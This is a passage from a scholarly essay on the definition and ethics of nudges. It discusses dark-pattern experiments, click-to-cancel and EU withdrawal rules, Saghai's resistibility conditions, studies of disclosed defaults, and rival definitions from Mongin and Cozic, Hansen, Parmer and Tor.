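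The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version offered a choice between accepting, which the screen recommended, and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" then had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data, and were asked why. In the aggressive version, people who still wanted to decline had to go through several screens about identity theft, and a countdown kept them on each screen for at least ten seconds. They then had to answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure.

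| Design | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Accept or decline | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Price made much less difference. People shown a fee of $2.99 a month accepted at about the same rate as those shown $8.99. The aggressive design annoyed people, and more of them abandoned the survey, but the mild design produced no such backlash. Less educated participants were especially likely to give in to the mild one.

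The mild design is hard to exclude under clause 5. Declining took one or two more clicks and a moment's thought, much less effort than filling in the form that Thaler and Sunstein accept for leaving a pension plan. Yet acceptance more than doubled. Even under the aggressive design, declining took only a minute or two, though that is a long time to spend refusing something on a website.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of friction, because the designs also used recommendations, loaded wording and a trick question. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing people were among the most effective. Of these three, only obstruction works mainly by making refusal take more time or effort. A trick question can take no extra time, and a person who misreads it may believe she has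 declined. A limit on the time and effort needed to opt out would therefore apply to the countdown timers but not to the trick question.

### Easy exit in law

Legislators can't leave "easy" as vague as Thaler and Sunstein do, because businesses need to know whether they are breaking the law. Two recent attempts to define it differ considerably.

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, adopted its click-to-cancel rule, which required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. Someone who had subscribed online had to be able to cancel online without talking to an agent. The cancellation requirements never took effect, because a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before the compliance deadline. The court ruled that the commission had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs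 and benefits. It did not object to the standard itself, and it left the commission free to start again.

A 2010 statute still requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, without saying what makes a mechanism simple. The commission used it against Amazon, alleging that canceling a Prime subscription took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, which also covered how it had enrolled people. Six clicks don't take long, but as the identity theft screens suggest, they can be enough to stop some people from opting out.

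The American rule's comparison between entry and exit is appealing because nobody has to set a time limit for cancelling. It suits subscriptions, which people usually take some step to start, but not automatic enrolment, where people join by doing nothing and any way of opting out takes more effort. It would also let a firm with a tedious sign-up form use an equally tedious one for cancelling.

Consumers in the European Union generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract they made at a distance, without giving a reason. A 2023 directive requires traders who make such contracts through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. It must be prominent, easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period. The customer identifies herself and the contract, then presses a second button to confirm, and the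 trader must send her an acknowledgement. Member states had to apply these requirements from 19 June 2026.

The withdrawal button is close to one-click paternalism, with a second click to prevent accidents. It removes the embarrassment and most of the paperwork. The 14-day limit may even help people who put things off, since on the last day the woman in the earlier example could no longer tell herself that she would cancel tomorrow. But the button has to be available only while the right to withdraw lasts, so a subscriber who first thinks of cancelling in the third week may still have to phone the office.

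## Resisting an influence one has not noticed

Unlike a subscriber looking for the cancel button, a diner who takes fruit because it is at eye level may not know that there was an influence to avoid. The pudding is one shelf down at the same price, so opting out would take almost no effort. But if she doesn't notice that the display is affecting her, it is not obvious how an easy opt-out helps her. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, quote the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who finds it "hard to see how someone could easily avoid something they are unaware of".

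In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?* (2013), the philosopher Luc Bovens discusses a more extreme case, in which an advertiser splices subliminal images into a film to sell more Coke. A viewer can still buy water for no more money or effort, so the images seem to satisfy clause 5. But she cannot notice an image when it appears, and Bovens denies that such images are nudges.

### Saghai's conditions

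Saghai suspects that people often can't easily avoid a nudge, because it changes how attractive the options look without their realising it. Besides requiring that the target keep all her options, he therefore requires that the influence be "substantially noncontrolling", meaning that she could easily not do what the nudger wants if she did not want to.

The idea comes from the ethicists Faden and Beauchamp, who place influences on a continuum of control. Coercion is always controlling, while rational persuasion never is, because the person willingly accepts the reasons she hears. Saghai's condition applies to influences that use neither threats nor reasons.

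To find out whether an influence meets the condition, he asks whether it is easily resistible. An influence is resistible if the target can oppose the pressure when she doesn't want to go along with it, and easily resistible if she can do so effortlessly. He says that she has this ability when three things are true:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the tendency that the pressure has triggered.
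3. Nothing in the influence or her circumstances significantly undermines the relatively effortless use of these capacities.

The first condition requires only that a person be able to notice the pressure, so an unannounced influence can meet it. Saghai cites psychological evidence that unconscious processes compare what we are doing with what we want and alert us to a mismatch. A diner who came in for pudding and finds herself reaching for an apple would probably notice the mismatch. The second condition covers both willpower and the ability to stop oneself from drawing a hasty conclusion.

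In practice, the third condition excludes the most influences. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and deference to authority can make resistance harder. One of Saghai's examples is a television medicine advertisement in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily. He calls this kind of influence a "behavioural prod". It leaves every option open and may use the same techniques as a nudge, but it exerts substantial control.

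For policies aimed at a group, he applies the test to the average member. Even so, the third condition may exclude more than he intends. He says an influence fails this condition if it tries to steer people already under mental strain. Many people in a hospital canteen are under such strain at the end of a night shift, so a fruit display there could be a prod at that hour even if it is a nudge at lunch.

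### The Montana drinking campaign

An example from Thaler and Sunstein's book helps explain Saghai's conditions. University campuses in Montana ran a campaign saying, accurately, that 81 percent of the state's college students have four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Students tend to overestimate how much others drink. The campaign gives them a lower number to start from and relies on their wish to be like everyone else.

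A student can easily become aware of the pressure, since the university publishes the drinking statistics openly. She can also inhibit the tendency to conform, for instance by reflecting that other people's habits are no reason to change her own. And because the figure is true, Saghai thinks she can safely rely on a quick judgment about it.

If the university had inflated the figure to 95 percent, the campaign would fail the third condition. Students expect a university to tell them the truth, so they would find it harder to reject the claim. A few might notice the inflation, but the average student would not, so the campaign would be a prod.

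Saghai says that the honest campaign qualifies as a nudge, although in his closing summary he names only the cafeteria and a default for generic medicines as nudges from the book. The conditions support counting the campaign as a nudge. However, the 81 percent figure can mislead even though it is accurate, because it presumably includes students who never drink and is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical drinker has.

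### People with no prior preference

Saghai distinguishes between influences that counter a person's preferences, those that help her act on them, and those that shape preferences where she had none. A health plan that supplies generic medicines by default may counter the preferences of patients who choose expensive brands for no good reason. It may also help patients act on a preference for generics when they don't know what the generics are called.

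Saghai's test asks whether a person could easily refuse an influence if she did not want to go along with it. Influences that shape a new preference are a problem for this test, because someone who is indifferent has no wish to refuse. In his original article, Saghai concludes that the test does not apply to her and that the influence is not a nudge, though it may not be very controlling either.

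This exception could exclude some of the best-known nudges. According to Saghai's article, a default pension fund would not be a nudge for the many workers who have no settled view on how much risk to take. It could be one for a worker who already wanted a different fund, but that worker is the most likely to switch. Saghai says it is debatable how often influences on health create a preference where there was none, but this seems to be common with pension funds.

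### The objections of 2013

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on Saghai's article, along with his reply. According to Saghai, Welch objected that his definition of easy resistibility was inconsistent with his account of the ability to resist. The indifferent worker shows one way the two can conflict. She may have both capacities and be under no strain, so she meets all three conditions for the ability to resist, but the definition doesn't apply to her. Saghai concedes in his reply that influences which shape new preferences "may or may not be easily resistible".

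The philosopher Gerald Dworkin objected that Saghai had overlooked the difference between having a capacity and exercising it. If a university lies to its students about drinking, they are as capable of checking the statistics as before, but they have no reason to check. Saghai accepted the distinction and revised his definition. Under the new version, a person can easily resist an influence if and only if nothing weakens the capacities she needs to oppose it or significantly undermines her relatively effortless exercise of them.

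He also redescribed the capacities as recognising and resolving a conflict between one's goals and one's behaviour. He says the recognition can be unconscious, since people often control themselves through habit rather than deliberation. This concession is larger than it looks, because the original conditions required the target to be capable of becoming aware of the pressure.

Bovens has doubts about the second condition. A woman who has seen a Coke advertisement can still drink a Pepsi if she wants one, so he thinks the condition must be about someone who craves Coke but wishes she didn't. He imagines a health campaign so effective that people say they could not face a Big Mac for breakfast even if they wanted to. Saghai would have to call this campaign a prod, while one that only helped people control their cravings could be a nudge. Bovens sees nothing wrong with the more effective campaign,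 and he would not object to one that left violent parents unable to hit their children.

Saghai replies that he never said prods were wrong, only that the degree of control matters morally, and that it matters most for choices that shape a person's life. His reply answers the moral complaint, but it makes the label "nudge" less useful as a sign that an influence is acceptable.

Another of Bovens's cases suggests that telling people about an influence is not enough to make it acceptable. A government announces that it will use subliminal images and lists on a website which images are in which shows. Bovens expects that viewers would still be upset if the images coaxed them into donating their organs or having fewer children. He suspects that the objection is to how the images work. In the cafeteria, people come to like healthy food by choosing it, while subliminal images change people's inclinations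 without any contribution from them.

### From resistibility to transparency

Many writers nevertheless think that people must be able to notice a nudge in order to resist it easily, and conclude that nudges should be transparent. De Marco and Douglas set out the argument like this:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the target can easily become aware of it.
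3. The target can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Most people who use the argument hold a weaker first premise, that being hard to resist counts strongly against a nudge but does not rule it out.

What the target has to become aware of matters. Suppose a driving licence form registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box. An applicant might know that registration is the default, that defaults make people more likely to register, or that an official chose this default for that reason. She might also know these things only in general. Hausman and Welch ask governments to inform people of efforts to exploit their "decision-making foibles", which a general announcement could do. Bovens, in an earlier paper, required that a watchful person be able to spot each instance and identify the intention behind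 it.

De Marco and Douglas also distinguish four kinds of transparency:

| Kind | A nudge is transparent when |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The nudger is able or willing to defend the policy in public |
| Actual disclosure | The nudger tells the public, or some of it, the relevant facts |
| Hypothetical awareness | The target, or a watchful target, can easily become aware of the facts |
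| Actual awareness | The target is aware of the facts |

Thaler and Sunstein's "publicity principle", which bars governments from policies they could not or would not defend to their citizens, requires only hypothetical disclosure. A minister's willingness to explain a cafeteria display doesn't help a diner who never hears the explanation. Bovens requires hypothetical awareness, and if "transparent" means this, the third premise is true almost by definition. If "transparent" means actually disclosed, the premise is false, because a well-informed diner can spot a display that nobody has announced. De Marco and Douglas's example of such a diner is Sunstein himself walking into the cafeteria.

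### Jacob and Liliana

De Marco and Douglas reject the second premise. They imagine a company whose head, Giovanni, wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and secretly has the canteen put them at eye level. Jacob has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for a healthier snack and takes it. He does not know that the display could influence him or that anyone arranged it, and he could not easily find out. De Marco and Douglas say that he has easily resisted the nudge.

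De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana, who is on a diet, because one could object that Jacob had nothing to resist, just as a person who walks past an advertisement in a language he can't read has not resisted it. The chocolate pudding tempts Liliana, partly because of where it is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception will make the next one easier, then takes the salad. In another version, she imagines that the pudding is mud, and the temptation fades. In both versions, she makes a small effort without knowing about Giovanni's plan.

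Someone could still object that Liliana resists a temptation and not a nudge, because she doesn't intend to defy anyone. In a blog post about the paper, De Marco and Douglas compare her to Lois Lane, who meets Superman but intends only to meet Clark Kent. They answer that if resisting a nudge required intending to defy someone, it would be much less plausible that nudges must be easy to resist. Under that requirement, a healthy display would be objectionable merely because a diner could not tell that somebody had arranged it, even if it barely affected her and she easily took the pudding she would have taken anyway.

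Liliana's case refutes the second premise as stated, since she had to notice her temptation but not its cause. Jacob's case is weaker because his choice shows mainly that the nudge did not suit him. De Marco and Douglas hold that anyone who intentionally acts against a nudge's aim has resisted it, but by that standard even people to whom the nudge was irrelevant can resist it.

Jacob and Liliana also both had a firm goal that the display worked against. Suppose 100 people use the canteen, and 50 take pudding when the display is neutral. After Giovanni's change, 60 do. Jacob and Liliana are among the 40 who still take salad, but the worry about unnoticed influence is mainly about the ten who switched. One of them might be a woman who isn't on a diet and has no strong feelings about lunch. She sees the pudding, wants it, and feels no conflict that would prompt her to stop and think. She could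 easily have taken the salad, but the display led her not to want it. Perhaps only learning about Giovanni's plan would have made her reconsider.

De Marco and Douglas limit their argument to individual targets and set aside the further issues that arise with whole populations. They suspect that many targets are like Jacob and Liliana. That may be true of the 40, but we can infer little from it about the ten.

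They also point out that openness can make a nudge harder to resist. If an employer explains that it enrols staff in a pension by default to increase their savings, some will take this as expert advice and stay in.

### What happens when people are told

Bovens once wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people say what treatment they would want if they were dying and unable to speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. (The article puts their number at 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.)

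Some people received a form with answers already checked in favour of comfort, and others received one with answers checked in favour of prolonging life. Half learned about the defaults before filling in the form. The rest learned afterwards and then completed a second form with nothing checked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

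| Form | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warning beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, after being told | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open about defaults with "little diminution" in their effect. That seems to understate the loss, since the warning cut the gap by more than 40 percent. With a warning, the default's effect was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments individually. The warning was also limited, because it explained that some answers would be checked in advance and how to change them, but not that people tend to leave such answers alone.

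Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, ran a laboratory experiment with real money. They set a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions and told some participants about the default's possible influence, its purpose, or both. An earlier version of the paper (2016) reports that the default raised contributions, and that disclosing its purpose, alone or with its influence, made no significant difference. The results for disclosing the influence alone were inconclusive. Bruns and colleagues also found no sign that the response depended on reactance, people's tendency to push back when they feel their freedom is being limited.

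Most later experiments had similar results. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews them and finds only one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure weakened the nudge. In that study, by Gråd and colleagues, disclosure lowered the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. Disclosure also weakened a nudge that used a social norm to encourage people to choose a risky lottery. But some disclosure messages increased compliance with a default.

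*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. The experiment on advance directives is not among them. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.23. This difference is not robust. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when the researchers used only studies that included a group with no nudge.

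Most of the evidence concerns defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 effects. Only two effects came from field experiments, both about food, and their average was close to zero. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which may explain part of the increase in compliance. Michaelsen suggests that a nudge with a disclosure may be a "double nudge", and describes a study in which the message alone had a somewhat larger effect than the default.

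Many participants may not have understood what the researchers told them. Michaelsen reports that in several studies only about half or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In one pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option when nobody mentioned it, and fewer than 60 percent noticed it when a message pointed it out. Elsewhere, 71 percent of students noticed a default without any disclosure. If the "transparent" and "covert" groups know roughly the same things, their similar choices are not surprising.

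Still, these results count against the claim that defaults work only on people who don't know about them, though they do not show that defaults are easy to resist. People who keep a default after a clear explanation may be happy with it, or they may want something else and find it hard to change. The share who keep it would be the same either way. Disclosure helps with Saghai's first condition, awareness of the pressure, but a tired or hurried person may still struggle to act on what she has learned.

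A better test would record what people wanted before they saw the default, then check whether those who wanted something other than the default chose it, with and without a warning. None of these experiments quite does this, but the advance directives provide weak evidence. Besides the questions about five treatments, the form had one about the overall goal of care. Around 80 percent chose comfort, regardless of their default or whether they were warned. The default affected only the choices about particular treatments, which people had probably thought about less.

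This fits Saghai's view that people with settled preferences can resist an influence, while people without them are open to having their preferences shaped. Loewenstein and colleagues also suggest that participants may have put more effort into the question about their overall goal. In an earlier study of seriously ill patients filling in real directives, the default had a large effect even on that question. Loewenstein and colleagues say this may be because those patients were less educated and had less definite preferences about the end of life.

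## Must a nudge exploit a flaw in reasoning? Rival definitions

None of the five clauses in Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 definition mentions reasoning, so a nudge can meet it without exploiting a flaw in reasoning. For example, a patient who has never thought about dialysis may leave a ticked box alone because she can't be bothered to change it, or because she takes the tick as a doctor's advice. Only the first looks like a failure of reasoning, but the box is a nudge either way. But two pages after giving that definition, Thaler and Sunstein write that "in accordance with our definition" a nudge is any factor that significantly alters the behaviour of Humans but that Econs would ignore. Econs reason perfectly, so this sentence seems to limit nudges to influences that depend on some imperfection in the person nudged.

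### Does the Econs test follow from the definition?

Mongin and Cozic point out that Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "our definition" is ambiguous. If the phrase refers back to the clauses, the Econs test is supposed to follow from them. If it refers to the rest of its own sentence, the Econs test is the real definition and the clauses are secondary.

They think the book runs three concepts together:

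1. A light nudge ("nudge 1") changes the conditions of choice only slightly. It forbids no options and leaves economic incentives roughly as they were.
2. A bias-using nudge ("nudge 2") relies on people's failures of rationality to get its result, whatever that result is. This is how they understand the Econs test.
3. A bias-correcting nudge ("nudge 3") counteracts failures of rationality for the chooser's benefit.

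They then ask whether an intervention that fits one description must also fit another, and conclude that it need not.

The Econs test would come close to following from the clauses if a light nudge had to leave options and incentives exactly as they were. Suppose an employee declines a pension, the firm rewords the form without changing the offer, and she accepts. If she had good reasons to decline, she should still decline. If she didn't, she was wrong to decline the first time. Either way, Mongin and Cozic argue, her decision was not fully rational. (This overlooks indifference. A shopper facing two identical tins has reason enough to take either, and it is no failure to take whichever is in front.)

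Even if her reasoning did fail, the firm may not have exploited the failure, since a clerk might have changed the framing by accident while retyping the form. A bigger problem is that the clauses allow new options and small changes in incentives, and a rational person can respond to both. Homer's sandwiches are one example. Another is a shopper who always buys the cheaper of two brands of rice and considers quality only when the prices are equal. When both cost $2, she buys the better one. If the shop takes a cent off the worse one, she switches. This is a large response to a tiny price change, but it follows her own priorities perfectly.

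The clauses don't follow from the Econs test either. An Econ would ignore the withdrawal of a decoy laptop, but clause 3 excludes the withdrawal because it removes an option. Mongin and Cozic add that an intervention based on loss aversion may have to change what people start with, and one based on overconfidence may greatly change their beliefs. Only framing reliably gives a light nudge, since it can work by changing only the description.

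So the Econs test does not follow from the 2008 definition. Taken strictly, the test might even exclude a one-click default, because an Econ would also keep the default if the benefit of switching were too small to justify the click.

### Using a bias and correcting one

Thaler and Sunstein never state the bias-correcting concept as a definition, but Mongin and Cozic find it behind most of the recommendations in Thaler and Sunstein's work. A cooling-off period gives a buyer time to undo a hasty purchase. A default limits the harm from procrastination, though it does not stop people from procrastinating. A rule that makes credit card companies separate interest from fees may help a customer with this month's bill and also teach her to look for fees in a mortgage.

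Writers easily confuse correcting a bias with using one. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (2025), for instance, describes the nudge approach as based on the idea that people's limitations need to be "overcome or leveraged", which covers both. A vaccination campaign that advertises the vaccine's success rate instead of the equivalent failure rate may persuade more people, but it uses their susceptibility to framing without reducing it. Plain information, by contrast, can correct a mistake without using any bias.

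The table gives a counterexample to each possible entailment. The teacher's bonus and the sandwiches are added illustrations, and the other cases come from Mongin and Cozic's discussion.

| An intervention can be | Without being | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Bias-using | Offering sandwiches to someone who prefers them to cake |
| Light | Bias-correcting | Packaging that helps a company sell more of its product |
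| Bias-using | Light | Paying a teacher $5,000 in advance and reclaiming it if her pupils do badly |
| Bias-using | Bias-correcting | Advertising a vaccine's success rate |
| Bias-correcting | Light | Heavily penalising imprudent choices |
| Bias-correcting | Bias-using | Giving people information or a sound argument |

Some interventions fit more than one description. The best-known is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Thaler devised with the economist Shlomo Benartzi. Workers agree now to save more when they get future pay rises. Present bias makes people put off saving, but it also makes them more willing to commit to saving later, and the scheme uses the second effect to overcome the first.

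Suppose a worker gives everything after today a weight of 0.7, and saving $100 will eventually bring her a benefit worth $120. Saving today is worth 0.7 × 120 − 100 = −16 to her, so she spends the money. If she is asked today to save next year instead, both the sacrifice and the benefit lie in the future. Agreeing is worth 0.7 × (120 − 100) = 14, so she signs up. When next year comes, saving is again worth −16 and she would rather spend, but the deduction will go ahead unless she stops it.

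The bias that keeps her from saving today makes her willing to promise to save later. Mongin and Cozic say that the scheme takes advantage of workers' self-deception about how much they will save, and that starting with small amounts and delaying the increases helps. If workers can leave easily, the scheme is also a light nudge. But a very easy exit makes it easier for her to give in to present bias next year. In this example, she will leave if the trouble of doing so amounts to less than $16 and she gets around to it.

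### Which biases are flaws?

A definition that requires a failure of rationality needs an account of what counts as one. Of the failures that Thaler and Sunstein list, Mongin and Cozic are confident about only two: framing effects and time inconsistency (abandoning one's own earlier plan without a good reason).

They reject "following the herd" as a category. Some taxpayers respond better to being told that most people in their area pay than to being told what their taxes fund. These taxpayers might be conforming, but they could also be hearing the first message as a warning to those who don't pay. Overconfidence may be a character trait, neither rational nor irrational. Loss aversion and attachment to the status quo need not be irrational either, because a rational person can care about changes from her current situation.

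Even the two secure cases are hard to identify in practice. Someone who drops a plan may have learned something new, and someone who responds to a change of wording may have good reason to think the two descriptions are not equivalent.

This makes automatic enrolment, the standard example of a nudge, hard to classify. Sunstein says that defaults work partly through inertia, which "undoubtedly counts as a behavioral bias". On Mongin and Cozic's account, a default uses a failure of rationality if a worker keeps postponing a change she intends to make. It is much less clear that the default does so if she only gives extra weight to the position she is already in.

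Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts that people have an inner Econ with stable preferences, whom a policymaker could consult to find out whether they have made a mistake. His doubt rests on the finding by behavioural economists that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. A vegetarian at a Chinese restaurant won't order steak, but her ranking of the unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might depend on her company or even the font on the menu. Similarly, he thinks many workers have no hidden preference about pensions for a default to reveal, and that the default influences the preference they form.

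This is a serious objection to using Econs as a standard of what is good for people, but it is a weaker objection to the Econs test. The test depends only on whether an Econ's choice would change with the default, so nobody needs to know which pension a worker's inner Econ would choose. Any Econ with stable preferences would choose the same plan under either default if switching were free, so the test can identify the default's influence even when the worker has no settled preference.

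### Facts, reminders, warnings and satellite navigation

Sunstein counts reminders, warnings and GPS devices as nudges. He calls many nudges "educative" because they leave people better able to choose for themselves, unlike noneducative ones such as a cafeteria layout. Econs reason perfectly from what they know, but an Econ in a strange city may not know the way and would use a GPS. So if a GPS is a nudge, a nudge need not be something Econs would ignore.

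Sunstein accepts the consequence. He writes that many nudges help people whether or not a bias is at work, and that defining nudges as the exploitation of biases is "a recipe for confusion". He wishes that *Nudge* had made more of what he calls navigability, meaning how easily people can get where they want to go. He also dislikes the word "exploit", which suggests something underhand, and prefers to say that nudges "take account of" biases. His complaint about tone is fair, but a definition with the new verb still wouldn't cover the GPS, which would be useful to somebody with no biases.

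Unlike Sunstein, Hansen does not count giving people plain facts as a nudge. He argues that it makes up for a lack of information rather than a cognitive limitation, and that it would influence Econs as well as Humans. It can still be libertarian paternalism if the aim is to help. Sound arguments are not nudges for a similar reason. Hansen accepts the unflattering result that persuading somebody with a fallacy is nudging, because fallacies persuade Humans but not Econs.

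Reminders are harder to classify. A patient who gets a text message about her dental appointment already knew the date, and an Econ with perfect memory would not need the message. Hansen divides the reminder into a part that informs and a part that makes the information salient at the right moment, and he counts only the second part as a nudge.

The same division helps classify warnings and GPS directions. A label that says a dish contains nuts gives a fact to a diner who didn't know it. If the restaurant prints "nuts" in red because diners overlook small type, the colour is a nudge on Hansen's view. A GPS gives a driver facts when it works out a route she doesn't know. When it repeats "turn left" just before the junction, it also makes up for her limited attention.

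Other writers exclude information more directly. Oliver (2013), in *From Nudging to Budging*, says that nudges must rely on automatic responses and avoid openly persuasive methods, which rules out simply informing people. He presents these as requirements of the 2008 book, although neither is among the five clauses. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, says that campaigns giving accurate figures for student drinking or tax compliance are not nudges, because they provide information that people can weigh for themselves. Saghai classed the drinking campaign as a nudge, arguing that it uses students' quick tendency to conform. Parmer and Saghai disagree partly about how students process the figure, which a definition can't settle.

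### What a broad definition costs

Hausman argues that a definition covering every influence that preserves freedom of choice would include far too much. It would count both a nephew who slips valium into his stingy uncle's dinner before asking for a loan and someone who offers voters a course in decision theory. Hausman doubts that one can say much about such a mixture of influences, except that they are not coercive and are meant to affect behaviour. He calls the whole group "steering" and keeps "nudging" for steering people by arranging the circumstances in which they choose. In his view, this is the only new part of Thaler and Sunstein's work, since people have been educating and flattering one another for millennia.

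The valium example is unfair to the 2008 text. Putting a drug in the uncle's food is not a way of presenting the loan to him, so it fails clause 1, and he can't easily avoid a drug he doesn't know about. The example works better against Sunstein's later formula, which mentions neither choice architecture nor easy avoidance. The course in decision theory is also awkward for that formula. It leaves people free to go their own way, but calling it a nudge would make the word cover almost any attempt to help people choose.

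A broad definition also makes research results harder to use. If a review averages the effects of defaults and leaflets, the average may describe neither, and a hospital deciding whether to send leaflets learns little from the success of automatic pension enrolment. A broad definition also distorts moral arguments, because a defender can answer an objection to defaults by pointing out that nobody minds a reminder, and a critic can condemn reminders because of what is wrong with some defaults. Hansen warns that if sending out information counts as nudging, any practitioner can claim to have always been nudging.

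Narrowing the definition has a drawback. An official who wants more people to claim a tax credit has to choose between explaining it better, sending a reminder and enrolling people automatically. Sunstein's use of "nudge" provides a convenient single word for all three.

### Four replacements

Hausman and Welch's 2010 definition keeps the limits on removing options and adding burdens, but also requires that the nudge be called for by flaws in individual decision-making and work "by making use of these flaws". Mongin and Cozic observe that this definition combines all three of their concepts. Save More Tomorrow qualifies, but on their reading the vaccination campaign doesn't, because it uses the framing effect without correcting it. A shopkeeper's display of sweets is also excluded if "called for" means that the customer needs help.

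Hansen starts from these two conditions but wants to count the shopkeeper's influence as a nudge. He therefore requires only that cognitive limits, biases, routines or habits make the influence possible, and that the influence work by making use of them. He notes that Thaler signs copies of the book with "nudge for good", which would be redundant if every nudge were benevolent. Hansen treats the Econs test as fundamental and the conditions about options and incentives as consequences of it. Econs respond to options, incentives and information, so any influence they would ignore must work independently of all three.

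Hansen's definition rests on a single idea, which explains why bans and taxes are not nudges instead of listing them as exceptions. But a policy that imposes a heavy charge can still contain a nudge in his sense, so his definition no longer guarantees that people who are nudged can cheaply do otherwise.

Parmer agrees that a nudge works through a particular kind of psychology but objects to calling it irrational at the outset. Whether nudging interferes with good reasoning is one of the questions that people want to ask about it, so a definition that mentions "flaws" or "deficiencies" carries what he calls "normative baggage". He builds his own definition on heuristics, rules that lead to a decision on the basis of only a few considerations. It has three parts:

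- A nudge is a feature of a situation that enables a person's disposition to decide by a heuristic.
- She is nudged when something triggers that disposition.
- She performs a nudged action when she decides by the heuristic and acts on the decision.

A pension default, for example, may enable the rule "if you can't make an informed decision, do nothing". A new employee who decides that she knows too little about pensions has triggered the rule, and if she then leaves the form alone, her staying in the plan is a nudged action. A colleague who feels well informed may have the same disposition and face the same default without triggering it. (Sunstein jokes that *Nudge* identified only one new heuristic, "yeah, whatever", which would produce the same result with less thought.)

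Parmer argues that a rule of thumb can be a good rule. Keeping a default is sensible when an employee knows less than the expert who chose it. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every relevant consideration, so people could not use a standard of good reasoning that required it. A nudge can therefore rely on a rule of thumb without relying on a mistake, although Parmer thinks it may still manipulate people.

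The drawback of this neutrality is that one has to know which heuristic people are using. Diners who take the first dish that is good enough are using a different heuristic from diners who take the first dish they see, and sales records may not show the difference. The classification can also vary from person to person. People usually weigh a tax as one consideration among others, but Parmer imagines someone who hates taxation so much that she automatically rejects anything with a consumption tax, and for her the tax could be a nudge.

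Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, offers a simpler test for whole interventions. Nudges are those that "appear primarily to use behavioral processes" to advance their goals. Tor drops every normative condition, so a nudge need not serve a good purpose or respect anyone's freedom. The definition excludes traditional disclosure of information, even though disclosure is not coercive. It also excludes taxes on harmful goods, even those inspired by behavioural research, presumably because they work mainly through the price. The word "primarily" leaves room for argument about mixed cases, such as a small charge whose effect depends partly on loss aversion.

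The next table applies these definitions to four cases. The first default takes one click to leave. The last, the small firm's pension plan described earlier, takes several steps and six weeks.

| Definition | One-click default | Plain fact | Small tax | Default with a costly exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five clauses of 2008 | Yes | Yes, if it counts as choice architecture | Yes, if the change is insignificant | No |
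| Sunstein (2018) | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear if the cost is only tedium |
| Hausman and Welch | Yes, if it uses a flaw to help people | No | No, if it works only through price | No |
| Hansen | Yes | No | Only any effect beyond the price | Only any effect beyond the exit cost |
| Parmer | Yes, if it enables a heuristic | No | Rarely | Yes, if it enables a heuristic |
| Tor | Yes | No | No, if it works mainly through price | Yes, if it works mainly through behavioural processes |

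The last column shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose one worker stays in the firm's plan because leaving would be more trouble than it is worth, and another stays because she keeps putting off the paperwork. An Econ might stay for the first worker's reason, so under Hansen's definition only the second worker is responding to a nudge. Under the 2008 definition neither is, because neither can leave easily and cheaply. The 2008 definition protects the workers better but doesn't explain why either stays.

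The 2008 definition requires that a nudge be easy to avoid. For an ethical argument about freedom of choice, that protection matters more than whether all nudges work in psychologically similar ways. Tor's definition would be more useful for a study of why people keep defaults, since it groups interventions that work in similar ways, whether or not they are easy to avoid. Confusion arises when someone shows that an intervention is a nudge in Tor's sense and then relies on the 2008 definition to conclude that people can easily avoid it.

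### Whether to keep the word

Mongin and Cozic consider keeping "nudge" as a loose classification, like "fish" or "planet", for interventions that often happen to share these properties. They think it might help people sort existing policies and invent new ones, but expect little theoretical progress from it. They recommend studying their three concepts separately.

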